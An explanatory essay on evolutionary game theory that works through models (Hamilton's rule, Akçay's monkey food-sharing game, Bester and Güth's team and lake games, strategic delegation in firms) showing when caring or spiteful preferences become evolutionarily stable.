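# Other-regarding preferences as an adaptive trait: how caring about others' payoffs can evolve

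## Caring about another's payoff as an inherited trait

An other-regarding preference is a disposition to act on how someone else fares as well as on how one fares oneself. Parents have it towards their children, and most people have it towards their friends. Economists also find it between strangers in the laboratory. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes how people honour a stranger's trust when they could keep the money, and refuse unfair offers even though refusing leaves them poorer. Some of this behaviour could be selfish, since a person who expects a low offer to be refused has a selfish reason to make a decent one. But this explanation still requires someone to be willing to lose money by refusing. Experimenters have also reported concern for a partner's welfare in capuchin monkeys and marmosets, with less certain results for chimpanzees.

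On a simple view of natural selection, caring about others' payoffs should not last. An individual's payoff is what it gains or loses materially in an interaction, and its fitness is its expected reproductive success. If a higher payoff raises fitness, as more food or safety plausibly does, an individual that gives up payoff for a partner leaves fewer offspring than one that keeps everything. Because offspring take after their parents, the givers should eventually disappear. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) trace the modern form of this problem to papers that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1963 and 1964.

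### Motives and fitness

Philosophers and biologists use the word "altruism" for different things, which has made the problem harder than it need be. Philosophers mostly mean a motive, wanting another's good for its own sake, while biologists mean behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's. Neither implies the other. An organism with no mind can be an altruist in the biologists' sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives an example, from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, of altruism only in the philosophers' sense: a parent may want nothing except its child's welfare, yet helping the child typically raises the parent's own fitness.

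The biologists' definition also counts gains and losses over a whole lifetime, as West and colleagues insist. An animal that feeds a neighbour today and is fed by it next week loses in the short term but gains overall. Robert Trivers named such exchanges "reciprocal altruism" in 1971, but they are mutual benefit in Hamilton's scheme because both sides gain. The scheme also includes selfishness (the actor gains, the other loses) and spite (both lose).

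A related distinction is between a behaviour's proximate cause, the mechanism that produces it in the individual, and its ultimate cause, the fitness consequence that explains why it exists. Both explanations can be correct, and neither replaces the other. The standard example is Niko Tinbergen's black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells out of the nest. The proximate cause is that they tend to remove objects that are light, frilly-edged, and white or egg-coloured. The ultimate cause is that removing the shells makes herring gulls and other aerial predators less likely to find the brood.

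Caring about a partner is a proximate cause of helping. Saying that people help because they care does not explain why selection gave them that mechanism. Koliofotis (2021), in *Evolutionary Explanations in Economics*, asks, as a separate question, why one proximate mechanism evolved when others could also have produced the same behaviour.

Hamilton's own answer to the puzzle of costly help was kinship. Let an act cost the actor c in fitness and bring the recipient b. The trait behind the act spreads if

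rb > c,

where r is relatedness. In models with a rare new trait, r measures how much likelier than chance it is that a bearer's partner carries the trait as well. Bearers all pay c, but to the extent r they also find themselves on the receiving end of another bearer's help, which is worth rb to them on average. For full siblings r is one half, so the help must bring the sibling more than twice what it costs the helper. Descent from common ancestors is by far the most common source of relatedness, though any process that sorts like with like will do.

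Care can evolve even between unrelated partners. Their r is zero, so Hamilton's rule requires c to be negative, but c is the carer's net loss of fitness over a lifetime and includes the effects of whatever the partner does in return. If the partner reacts to being cared for, c may well be negative.

### Two people on one lake

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a small example with two people who fish the same lake. Each chooses how much effort to put in. If one puts in x and the other y, the first has the payoff

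w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)·x − x².

The last term is the cost of effort. The expression in brackets is the return on each unit of effort, which falls as the other person takes more of the fish. Alger uses w to represent fitness directly.

An individual's *preference function* is what it acts to maximise, and it need not be the same as w. Alger calls people fitness-maximizers if their preference function is w. Calculus shows that such a person does best to choose x = 5 − y/4. When two of them meet, the only pair of efforts at which neither wants to change their own is 4 and 4, and each earns 16. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the *behavioural equilibrium* of the two partners given their preferences.

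Suppose a rare mutant appears in this resident population. Its preference function is its own payoff minus half its partner's. This is spite, but the same mechanism matters for care. The mutant's best effort is 5 − y/8, where y is its partner's effort, so it cuts back less than a resident does when its partner fishes harder.

| Who meets whom | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two fitness-maximizers | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
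| A fitness-maximizer and a spiteful mutant | 3.87 and 4.52 | 14.98 and 16.02 |
| Two spiteful mutants | 4.44 and 4.44 | 14.81 and 14.81 |

While mutants are rare, nearly everybody, mutants included, meets a resident. So the comparison that decides whether the mutant spreads is 16.02 against the 16 that residents earn from each other, and the mutant wins by a hair. A trait is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, no rare mutant can displace it in this way. Plain pursuit of one's own fitness fails the test here. (A mutant this spiteful does not sweep the population either. Above a share of about 13 per cent the mutants run into each other often enough to fall behind.)

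In this calculation, behaviour changes much faster than preferences do. Within a lifetime, preferences determine behaviour, as partners adjust to each other until they reach the equilibrium. Across generations, the payoffs at that equilibrium determine which preferences spread. Offspring inherit the weight of −1/2, not the effort of 4.52. Their effort depends on that weight and on their partner. Alger and Weibull point out that the models do not require people always to reach an equilibrium. The condition is only that, if behaviour does settle at one, mutants should not do better there than residents.

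It matters that people inherit preferences and then choose their efforts. If they inherited efforts directly, a mutant fixed at 4.52 facing a resident fixed at 4 would earn 15.73 and lose out. An effort of 4 would be stable, and the population would look exactly as if its members maximised their own fitness. With inherited preferences, the mutant still loses about 0.27 by fishing harder than is good for it, which is the direct effect of the preference on its bearer. But the resident now responds by cutting its effort from 4 to 3.87, which gives the mutant extra fish worth about 0.29. This indirect effect is the only reason a preference other than self-interest can spread.

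The margin is thin because the mutant's bias is large. With a weight of only −0.1, the direct loss drops to 0.011, while the indirect gain is still 0.054. In general, near the maximum of a smooth payoff function, a slight departure from self-interest barely lowers its bearer's payoff, whereas the partner's reaction grows in proportion to the departure. So if partners react at all, some small bias in the right direction should benefit its bearer. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed in *What to Maximize if You Must* that this holds for nearly all games and nearly all families of bias.

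Which direction selection favors depends on the game. In the lake, actions are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that more effort by one person lowers the return on the other's effort. Actions are *strategic complements* if more effort by one partner raises the return on the other's, as often happens in teamwork. Changing the minus sign in the bracket to a plus, so that the return is 10 + y/2, makes the actions complements. Two fitness-maximizers then settle at an effort of 6.67 each and earn 44.44. A mutant that puts a weight of +0.1 on its partner's payoff works harder, at 6.85. Its partner responds by working harder too, at 6.71, and the mutant earns 44.57, so it spreads.

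In that pair the partner earns 45.04, more than the mutant does. The trait still spreads, because selection depends on how the mutant does relative to the rest of the population, most of whom earn 44.44 from each other. West and colleagues similarly criticize definitions of altruism that measure cost only against the members of one's own group. By the biologists' lifetime standard the mutant is not an altruist, since caring has left it with more offspring, but its preference still gives real weight to another's payoff. Once everybody has the trait, everybody earns 45.18, up from 44.44. On the lake, the weight of −0.1 also takes over the whole population, even though it lowers everybody's payoff from 16 to 15.83.

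These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that partners know each other's preferences, or come to act as if they did. A fisher who cannot tell a spiteful partner from an ordinary one has no reason to give way to the spiteful one. Alger and Weibull conclude from the literature that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that rare mutants almost never meet each other.

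The modeller must also decide which preferences can arise, and no theory settles that choice. Most of the work uses the additive form above, one's own payoff plus α times the partner's, where α = 0 is self-interest and α = 1 counts the partner as much as oneself. Other models multiply the two payoffs and make the weight an exponent, β. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, think this second form reflects the everyday fact that people in need may care less about others. Alger regards it as an open question whether the results extend to other families of preference.

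A preference function is a compact description of what an individual chooses. Economists do not suppose that anyone computes it, and a positive α could reflect warm feeling, a sense of duty or habit.

### From commitment to negotiation

The idea that people can benefit from not being purely self-interested predates the models. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that committing oneself to a threat or promise can be a strategic advantage. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied this idea to tastes. A blush may give away a lie, but being known to blush can be an advantage where business depends on trust. The tastes that emerge in Frank's model commit people to acts that will look unattractive when the time comes.

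Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari gave the idea its usual mathematical form in 1992. In their model, selection acts on preferences, and preferences determine actions. They found that a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable in a simple game between two players who knew each other's preferences. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named this the *indirect evolutionary approach* in 1998. Much of the early work dealt with reactions that come too late to help. In Güth's *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), for instance, individuals retaliate against someone who has harmed them even though the damage is done, and those with an incentive to retaliate have more reproductive success.

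Biologists developed a similar idea from a different starting point. In the standard evolutionary game, each player chooses one action, once. McNamara, Gasson and Houston (1999), in *Incorporating rules for responding into evolutionary games*, objected that real animals often react to each other over a series of moves and so negotiate the final outcome. Their example was a pair of animals feeding their young. In such a model, a parent inherits a rule for responding, which sets its effort at a base level minus some multiple of its partner's last effort.

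Alger observes that a response rule of this kind is the same kind of object as the best response of an individual with a preference. In the lake example, the fitness-maximizer's rule was 5 − y/4 and the spiteful mutant's was 5 − y/8. The weight on the partner's payoff changed the slope of the mutant's response but not its base level, whereas both can evolve in the negotiation models. *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues, 2009) combined the two lines of work by having individuals inherit objectives that determine their responses.

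## Two animals that give each other food

Akçay and colleagues worked their theory out on one small game, and a reader can check almost everything in it by hand. Akçay, in *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses*, pictures the players as two capuchin monkeys, one with a supply of apples and the other with carrots. Each can hand some of its food to the other. If the first gives an amount a₁ and the second gives a₂, the first monkey's payoff, which stands for how much it grows by the end of the day, is

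u₁ = √a₂ − a₁²

and the second monkey's payoff is the same with the labels swapped. The square root means that the first few bites of the other's food are worth the most. The square means that giving becomes more painful the more one has already given. The monkeys are unrelated.

A monkey's own payoff is highest when it gives nothing, whatever its partner does. Two selfish monkeys therefore give nothing and earn 0. If both gave the same amount a, each would earn √a − a², which reaches a maximum of about 0.47 when a is about 0.40.

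The payoff is separable, meaning that no term contains both gifts. The amount a monkey loses by giving does not depend on what it receives, so the gifts are neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes. If one monkey responds to the other's giving, the reason must be the monkeys' preferences.

### What the monkeys want

Each monkey tries to increase an objective, which is its own payoff times its partner's payoff raised to an inherited power β:

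x₁ = u₁ · u₂^β.

When β = 0, the second factor drops out and the monkey is selfish. When β = 1, the monkey cares about the product of the two payoffs and gives them equal weight.

The exponent works as a weight on the partner's payoff, but the weight is not constant. Suppose the first monkey considers giving a little more. Each extra unit costs it 2a₁ and brings its partner 1/(2√a₁). Calculus shows that the objective goes up if

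β · (u₁/u₂) · 1/(2√a₁) > 2a₁.

The monkey values one unit of its partner's payoff as much as β·u₁/u₂ units of its own. This rate is β when the two are doing equally well, higher when the monkey is doing better than its partner, and lower when it is doing worse.

Akçay and colleagues let the monkeys find their gifts by trial, or hill-climbing. Each monkey adjusts its gift slightly whenever doing so would raise its objective. Suppose two monkeys with β = 0.325 start by giving 0.05 each. An extra unit would cost the giver 0.10 and bring the partner 2.24, which the giver values at 0.73, so both give more. If they started at 0.30, an extra unit would cost 0.60 and the weighted benefit would be only 0.30, so both would give less. From either starting point, they reach their behavioural equilibrium at about 0.187 each, where the cost and weighted benefit of an extra unit are both 0.37.

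(The exchange does need a start from both sides. A monkey that gives and gets nothing has a negative payoff, and a fractional power of a negative number has no meaning here. If neither has given anything, a lone gift only leaves the giver worse off.)

For two monkeys with the same β, the equilibrium condition is 2a = β/(2√a), or

4a^(3/2) = β.

More caring pairs give more, and up to β = 1 they also earn more.

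### How strongly the partner responds

Suppose one monkey changes its gift slightly and keeps it at the new level while the other goes on adjusting its own. The response coefficient ρ is how much the second monkey's gift changes per unit of change in the first's. A monkey that gives more therefore gets more in return if ρ is positive and less if it is negative. Akçay notes that many models of social evolution implicitly assume that ρ is zero.

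In the food game, ρ is positive because how much a monkey values the other's payoff relative to its own depends on both payoffs. When the first monkey gives more, the second becomes better off and the first slightly worse off. The second then values the first's payoff more relative to its own, so it gives more too.

The exact size follows from the second monkey's equilibrium condition. Written out for unequal gifts, this is

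4a₂^(3/2) · (√a₂ − a₁²) = β · (√a₁ − a₂²).

Letting a₁ change by a small amount, asking how a₂ must change to keep the two sides equal, and then setting both gifts to their common value gives

ρ = (1 + β) / (4 + β/4).

Even a barely caring monkey responds noticeably: as β shrinks towards zero, ρ approaches one quarter. At β = 1 it is 0.47. (A monkey with β at exactly zero does not respond at all, since it gives nothing whatever its partner does.)

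### What selection does with β

Consider a mutant with a slightly higher β than the residents around it. Higher β makes it give slightly more, say by a small amount d. The extra giving costs it 2a·d. Its partner responds by giving ρ·d more, and this is worth ρ·d/(2√a) to the mutant. If the second amount is larger than the first, the mutant does better than the residents and spreads. If it is smaller, a mutant with a slightly lower β spreads. A stable population has to sit where the two amounts are equal:

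2a = ρ · 1/(2√a),

that is, where the marginal cost of giving equals ρ times the marginal benefit of receiving.

The monkeys' own equilibrium condition was that marginal cost equals β times marginal benefit. Both conditions can hold only if

β = ρ.

The stable weight on the partner's payoff equals the strength of the partner's response. A monkey with weight β gives as though a fraction β of any benefit it provides came back to it, while its partner actually returns a fraction ρ at the margin. If β is smaller than ρ, the monkey gives too little and misses returns that would have more than made up for the extra food. If β is larger, it gives beyond the point where the returns make up for the food it loses. Selection therefore favours a monkey whose concern for its partner matches the partner's response, even though the monkey doesn't calculate this.

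The last step did not depend on the square roots. For any two partners in the same position with equal payoffs, cost equals weight times benefit under their preferences and response times benefit under selection, so the weight must equal the response. The form of the preferences also matters little. For objectives that add the payoffs, with weight α on the partner's, Alger gives the condition that α times the effect of one's preference on one's own action must equal its effect on the partner's action. The second effect divided by the first is ρ, so α = ρ. This rule requires that the partner's action affect one's own payoff, since otherwise influencing that action by caring would bring no benefit.

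In the food game, setting β equal to (1 + β)/(4 + β/4) gives β² + 12β − 4 = 0, whose positive solution is β = √40 − 6, or about 0.325. Akçay and colleagues found the same value.

| β of both partners | Gift | Payoff to each | Response ρ | Effect of selection on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.285 | 0.27 | raises it |
| 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.350 | 0.30 | raises it |
| 0.325 | 0.187 | 0.398 | 0.325 | none |
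| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.36 | lowers it |
| 1 | 0.397 | 0.472 | 0.47 | lowers it |

Because ρ changes slowly as β changes, ρ is greater than β when β is below 0.325 and less than β when β is above it. Selection therefore pushes β towards 0.325 from both sides. This stable weight is well below the one that would be best for everybody, but it gives 84 per cent of the best possible payoff.

In a population with β = 0.1, residents give each other 0.086 and each get a payoff of 0.285. A mutant with β = 0.2 gives its resident partner 0.123, and the partner responds by giving 0.095. Giving more lowers the mutant's payoff by 0.008, but the larger return gift raises it by 0.015. The mutant therefore gets 0.293 and spreads, although its partner gets even more, 0.341.

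In a population with β = 0.5, an animal that cares less does better. Residents earn 0.438. A mutant with β = 0.4 saves 0.012 by giving less and loses 0.010 because its partner gives less in return, so it earns 0.440.

Mutants with a weight above or below the stable one earn less than the residents. One with β = 0.1 earns 0.386, compared with the residents' 0.398. A completely selfish mutant does far worse. It gives nothing, so its partner loses by giving food and soon stops, and both end up with nothing. Akçay describes this as the positive feedback making deviations unprofitable.

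In a population of completely selfish monkeys, a rare caring mutant meets residents who give nothing whatever it does. It gives nothing to them either, so it earns 0 like everyone else. Only when two mutants happen to meet can they feed each other and earn a positive payoff. The selfish population is therefore not evolutionarily stable. Care first spreads through these rare meetings, and feedback between partners' giving drives its spread only after that.

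### The same rule without any preferences

ρ also appears in models where nobody wants anything. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, study two individuals who play a long series of rounds. In each round a player either cooperates, which costs it c and gives the other b, or defects, which costs and gives nothing. Each player inherits a preferred action and a probability ρ of overriding it and copying what the other did in the last round.

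Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and ρ = 0.5. When an intrinsic cooperator meets an intrinsic defector, each sometimes copies the other, so the defector sometimes cooperates and the cooperator sometimes defects. On average the cooperator earns 0.33 per round and the defector 1.67. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0. A rare cooperator among defectors therefore does better than they do (0.33 versus 0), and a rare defector among cooperators does worse than they do (1.67 versus 2). With ρ = 0.2 both comparisons reverse, because a cooperator paired with a defector earns −0.33 and the defector earns 2.33.

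The dividing line is ρb > c, whatever the share of cooperators in the population. Van Cleve and Akçay note that this is equivalent to the rule in the 2009 paper. It is also Hamilton's rule with ρ in the place of relatedness: the benefit comes back because the partner tends to do what one has done, and the partner's genes don't matter. (When partners are both related and responsive the two quantities interact, and one cannot simply add them.)

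In this second model individuals inherit ρ, whereas in the food game they inherit β, which determines ρ. Van Cleve and Akçay's more general model does not specify the mechanism. The inherited trait could be the way a hormone works in some region of the brain, for example. A change in that trait in one individual changes its own action and, through the negotiation, its partner's action. The change in the partner's action divided by the change in the individual's own action gives ρ. A researcher could in principle estimate ρ this way without knowing what the animals are trying to achieve.

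### Where the response comes from

Since the stable weight equals ρ, care evolves when partners respond positively. Akçay and colleagues find that, in general, care is more likely to evolve when the payoffs and the objectives are both synergistic. Payoffs are synergistic when the partners' actions are strategic complements. Akçay's example is two animals mobbing a predator, whereas the efforts of two parents feeding the same young are substitutes. An objective is synergistic when the partner's payoff counts for more the better the individual itself does, as in the multiplied form.

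The food game has only the second kind of synergy. A monkey that maximizes the weighted sum u₁ + α·u₂ gives until 2a₁ = α/(2√a₁). This condition doesn't depend on the partner's gift, so the monkey gives the same amount to a generous partner as to a stingy one. Therefore ρ is zero and the stable α is zero.

Two adders with α = 0.325 give each other 0.187 and earn 0.398 each, exactly like two multipliers with β = 0.325. An observer who saw only matched pairs could not tell the populations apart. They differ only in how their members would behave towards somebody unlike them, and this decides which population can last. A selfish mutant among the adders still receives 0.187 while giving nothing, so it earns 0.433 and spreads, but among the multipliers it earns nothing.

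Payoff synergy can be built into the game by adding a bonus that grows with both gifts, for example 0.2·a₁·a₂, to each monkey's payoff. Working through the same steps gives these stable weights:

| | Separable payoffs | Payoffs with the joint bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Objective adds the payoffs | 0 | 0.07 |
| Objective multiplies the payoffs | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Either kind of synergy alone supports some care, and the two together support the most. With a bonus of this size, the form of the objective matters much more than the payoffs do. Akçay shows the same dependence on payoffs over a range of cases, with the stable level of care rising steadily as the partners' actions become more complementary.

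Alger's 2023 survey gives a different account of the general result. According to the survey, if actions are complements, a population with the stable β behaves more generously than one whose members inherit their actions directly, and if actions are neutral, the two populations behave identically. The claim about neutral actions conflicts with the food game that the survey uses to introduce the model. Gifts in that game are neutral, but monkeys with the stable β give 0.187, while monkeys that inherited their gifts directly would evolve to give nothing. The survey's account is correct for objectives that add the payoffs, but it leaves out half of the synergy for objectives that multiply them. The table above shows the contrast between the two kinds of objective.

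The slip may come from a remark in the survey, where Alger calls the two classes qualitatively similar. Taking the logarithm of an objective doesn't change which choice is best, and the logarithm of u₁·u₂^β is ln u₁ + β·ln u₂, which looks like the added form. But this sum adds logarithms of payoffs, not the payoffs themselves. A logarithm rises more slowly as the payoff grows, which is why a well-off monkey cares more about a poor partner.

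Akçay writes the condition for "synergy of objectives" as a positive cross-derivative, meaning that the animal values one payoff more as the other rises. This condition depends on the formula used, because the cross-derivative is positive in the multiplied form and zero in the logarithmic form, even though both describe the same animal. Both forms give the same rate at which the animal would trade its own payoff for its partner's, β·u₁/u₂, and this rate rises when the animal is doing relatively well. It is more useful to look for this pattern in real animals than for any particular formula.

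Akçay quotes Robert Trivers's advice to begin with the effects of behaviour on actors and recipients, and to treat internal motivation as a secondary problem for afterwards. In the food game, this approach gives no determinate answer, because the payoffs are fixed but the outcome of selection depends on what animals inherit. Selection leads to no giving if they inherit gift sizes or a weight in a sum, and to gifts of 0.187 if they inherit an exponent in a product. Akçay accepts the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, but argues that every model of ultimate causes already contains some proximate mechanism, whether or not the modeller mentions it. The food game seems to support this argument. The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumed mechanism, and Akçay and colleagues chose the multiplied objective as an example, not because anyone had measured it in monkeys.

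### When disagreement is costly

At the stable equilibrium neither monkey wants to change its own gift, but each would still like the other's to be larger. An extra unit of food from the partner would raise the receiver's payoff by 1.15 and lower the partner's payoff by 0.37. The receiver counts the partner's loss at only 0.325 of its size, so its own gain easily outweighs it.

Akçay and Van Cleve (2008), in *The evolution of cooperation by mutual regard*, found that the stable level of mutual care rises if this kind of conflict itself reduces payoffs. As disagreement reduces payoffs more, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains compared with having no agreement. In the food game, no agreement means no food and a payoff of 0 for both, so the product is u₁·u₂.

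That is the objective of a monkey with β = 1. When both partners have this objective, they maximise the same quantity, so they want the same pair of gifts. Disagreement at equilibrium is proportional to 1 − β², so it disappears at β = 1. The pair then gives 0.397 each and gets the best possible payoff, 0.472. If quarrelling lowers payoffs, it makes sense that selection would favour animals with less to quarrel about.

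Without a loss from conflict, β = 1 would not last. The response there is only 0.47, so a mutant that cared a little less would save more by giving less than it lost through its partner's reaction. For β = 1 to last, the loss from conflict must outweigh this net gain. It might in many real interactions, for instance where two animals lose feeding time to disputes, but that depends on how much they lose, which the food game does not specify.

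### Why the partners should adjust honestly

The analysis above assumes that each monkey follows its own objective in small steps and does not hold back to look needy, pretend to have a different β, or predict its partner's reactions and exploit them. This assumption needs justification.

The theory's assumption that preferences are fully observable is less demanding than it may seem. A monkey has to notice how much food it gets and roughly how well its partner is doing, and to feel whether giving a bit more or a bit less is more rewarding, but it doesn't need to know its partner's β. It sees its partner's preferences only through what the partner does. Full observability could therefore arise from repeated dealings, without a signal of character like the blush in Frank's argument.

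However, the two animals must interact repeatedly over a long period. A monkey that stops giving at the equilibrium earns 0.433 instead of 0.398 until its partner responds. This temporary gain doesn't affect fitness in the model, because fitness depends only on the payoffs after both animals' behavior has settled. If partners respond slowly or the relationship is about to end, the gain could make stopping the better strategy.

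Now suppose one monkey knows exactly how a resident will respond to any gift and can hold its own gift at any level. It will choose the gift at which its marginal cost equals ρ times its marginal benefit, which is also the condition that defines the stable population. So against residents with β = 0.325, its best gift is 0.187, and it gains nothing by manipulating them, because it earns 0.398, the same as everyone else. A gift of 0.10 would earn it 0.385, and a gift of 0.25 would earn it 0.393. Manipulation would help at any other β. Among residents with β = 0.1, for example, the monkey would do better by giving more than they do.

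This is a good defence against animals that stick to some other gift, but it isn't complete. A monkey that always gives 0.187, whatever its partner does, earns exactly what a resident earns. Selection neither favours nor removes such monkeys, so they could slowly become common by chance. Because they never adjust their gift, a selfish mutant that met one would keep the 0.433. The weight is stable only because animals respond to their partners, and the game doesn't penalise those that stop responding. Partners that refuse to adjust can do more damage in other kinds of games, where refusing brings an advantage.

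In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk raise this objection to the indirect evolutionary approach in general. They argue that its models artificially restrict agents' strategies by assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. Dropping the restriction can undermine the finding that selection favours caring about others.

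Akçay and colleagues can reply that the restriction describes how animals work. In their account, the objective represents an internal sensation of reward, and an animal that gives food because giving feels good has no separate mechanism for faking that motive. This is plausible for a monkey but much less so for a person, who can plan ahead and pretend. Even for a monkey, only evidence about brains and behaviour could establish it.

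The way an animal adjusts is presumably as heritable as what it wants, so a fuller model would let selection act on both. McNamara and colleagues' negotiation models do something close to this, since parents in them inherit the response rule itself. Alger reports that an unresponsive rule, which always plays the action that would be stable without negotiation, is evolutionarily stable, but so are some rules that respond to the partner. Selection on the adjustment itself therefore doesn't have to eliminate responsiveness, though it doesn't guarantee it.

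## Team effort and shared resources: when care evolves and when spite does

In the food game, the monkeys responded to each other only because of how they weighed the two payoffs. In most joint activity, such as on the lake or in a team, the payoffs alone give partners a reason to respond to each other.

The economists Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked what selection does to caring in such cases, and later work has mostly used their game. (A journal published the paper in 1998.) If an individual puts in effort x and its partner puts in y, the individual's payoff is

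(m + ky)·x − x².

Here m is the return on a unit of effort when the partner does nothing, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, is the amount each unit of the partner's effort adds to that return. The lake with two fishers is the case m = 10 and k = −1/2. A positive k makes the efforts strategic complements, as in teamwork. Each individual acts to maximise its own payoff plus α times its partner's.

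### The stable weight

If an individual adds a little effort, its own payoff changes at the rate m + ky − 2x and its partner's at the rate ky. With weight α it stops adding effort when

m + ky − 2x + αky = 0, or x = m/2 + k(1 + α)·y/2.

The second equation contains the response coefficient. When one partner does a unit more, the other changes its effort by

ρ = k(1 + α)/2.

Even a selfish individual responds here, with ρ = k/2, whereas a selfish monkey never did. Care strengthens the response and spite weakens it.

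The stable weight equals the response, as it did in the food game. Setting α = k(1 + α)/2 gives

α = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight has the same sign as k and does not depend on m, so care evolves between partners whose efforts are complements, and spite between partners whose efforts are substitutes. The stable weight approaches 1 as k approaches 1, but falls only to −1/3 as k approaches −1. These limits differ in size because the response that makes either trait advantageous gets stronger as care grows and weaker as spite grows.

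Bester and Güth did not find the spiteful half of this result because they allowed only weights from 0 to 1. *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, 鵜野's Japanese review of their paper, explains that selfishness is the only stable outcome in the lake example within that range. It was stable because the model excluded the negative weights that could invade. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, allowed negative weights and found that selfishness was no longer stable.

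### A team and a lake

The earlier teamwork example has m = 10 and k = 1/2, which gives a stable weight of 1/3. Two partners with this weight put in 7.5 each and earn 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for selfish partners. The most they could each earn is 50, by putting in 10 each, but only partners with α = 1 would do so. The table gives the payoff to the individual in each row.

| Team effort | Selfish partner | Caring partner (α = 1/3) |
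|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 44.44 | 46.49 |
| Caring individual (α = 1/3) | 44.63 | 46.88 |

In a mixed pair, the selfish partner earns more than the caring one, 46.49 against 44.63, but selection depends on how an individual's payoff compares with those of the rest of the population, not just its partner's. The caring row is higher in both columns, so a caring individual earns more than a selfish one would with the same partner, whether that partner is caring or selfish.

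On the lake the stable weight is −0.2.

| Shared lake | Selfish partner | Spiteful partner (α = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 16.00 | 15.58 |
| Spiteful individual (α = −0.2) | 16.07 | 15.63 |

A spiteful fisher also earns more than a selfish one against either type of opponent, but two spiteful fishers earn 15.63 each, while two selfish ones earn 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing the harmful option whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had chosen it. Here the options are preferences, and selection, not the fishers, determines which one spreads.

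The mutant with α = −1/2 that invaded the lake earlier gained by making its selfish partner fish less, but a less spiteful mutant would have earned more. A rare mutant with any weight between 0 and about −0.56 can invade a population of selfish fishers, and it earns the most, 16.07, at about −0.27. Once spiteful fishers are common, they respond less to each other, so each gains less by fishing harder, and the weight settles at −0.2.

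In Hamilton's scheme the rare spiteful fisher counts as selfish, since it gains while its partner loses. Only its motive is spiteful.

Bester and Güth concluded that altruism depends on context, but an animal may inherit a single weight that applies to several kinds of interaction. Suppose the same individuals spend half their time on the lake and half in the team. The stable weight would be −0.2 for the lake alone and 1/3 for the team alone. Selection on a single weight for both settles at about 0.15, well above the midpoint, because the team involves more effort and larger payoffs. These individuals show some restraint on the lake and earn 16.2 there. A researcher who studied them only on the lake would observe care, although the theory predicts spite there.

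### The sign rule

The result also holds for payoff functions other than Bester and Güth's. Alger reports a theorem that she and Jörgen Weibull proved in 2012 for any smooth payoff function, provided that each pair of partners has exactly one behavioural equilibrium and each partner's action affects the other's payoff. For unrelated partners who know each other's preferences, a stable weight α must be negative when actions are substitutes, positive when they are complements, and zero when they are neither.

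Whether partners help or harm each other does not enter into the rule. Bester and Güth's game hides this, because k settles both matters at once: with a positive k the partner's effort is welcome and also raises the return on one's own. Two parents feeding one brood are a case where the two come apart. Suppose the parents are unrelated, deliver x and y, and each has the payoff

12(x + y) − (x + y)² − x².

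Each parent benefits from the other's deliveries, but the more one brings, the less the chicks need from the other. A parent that cares a little less about its mate delivers less, and the mate makes up part of the difference. The stable weight on the mate's payoff is therefore negative, at −0.38. Parents with that weight deliver 1.66 each and earn 26.05, while two selfish parents deliver 2 each and earn 28. Each would do best, at 28.8, if both delivered 2.4.

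Alger suggests an indirect test for when nobody can measure the weight. The researcher calculates the effort that would be stable if animals inherited efforts directly, here 2, and checks whether real animals do less. A shortfall would fit the theory, but any unmeasured loss of fitness from feeding would also produce one.

In all three examples, shared care would raise everybody's payoff and shared spite lowers it, but this is not true of every game. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, compares groups whose members all have the same weight, without asking how the weight evolved, and finds games in which mildly caring groups earn less than selfish ones. This happens only at unstable equilibria. Here, an equilibrium is stable if, when one's partner does slightly more than the equilibrium action, one's own best reply rises by less than the partner's increase. In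 Milchtaich's example, a market with two equilibria, more concern for the other firm raises profits at the stable equilibrium and lowers them at the unstable one. In Bester and Güth's game, ρ is always between −1 and 1 at the stable weight, so caring groups cannot earn less for this reason.

Possajennikov points out that whether partners treat their actions as complements or substitutes depends on their preferences as well as on the payoffs. The formula for ρ contains the factor 1 + α, so a weight α below −1 would reverse the direction of the response. Such extreme spite never becomes stable in Bester and Güth's game, but in a broader class of quadratic games, evolution shapes whether partners' actions end up as complements or substitutes.

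### Owners who give their managers the wrong goals

Economists had already found the same mechanism in the theory of the firm. Suppose two firms produce similar goods at no cost, and each sells at a price of 10 minus its own output and minus half the other's. Each firm's profit then has the same formula as the fisher's payoff, with output in place of effort. If each manager maximises their own firm's profit, each firm produces 4 and earns 16.

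John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), showed that an owner can do better by hiring a manager whose goal differs from the owner's. In Vickers's version, the manager maximises profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. A rival who knows about the bonus expects high output and produces less, which raises the owner's profit. The rival firm's owner can offer a bonus too. When neither owner can gain by changing the bonus, it is about 0.53 per unit, and each firm produces 4.21 units and earns 15.51.

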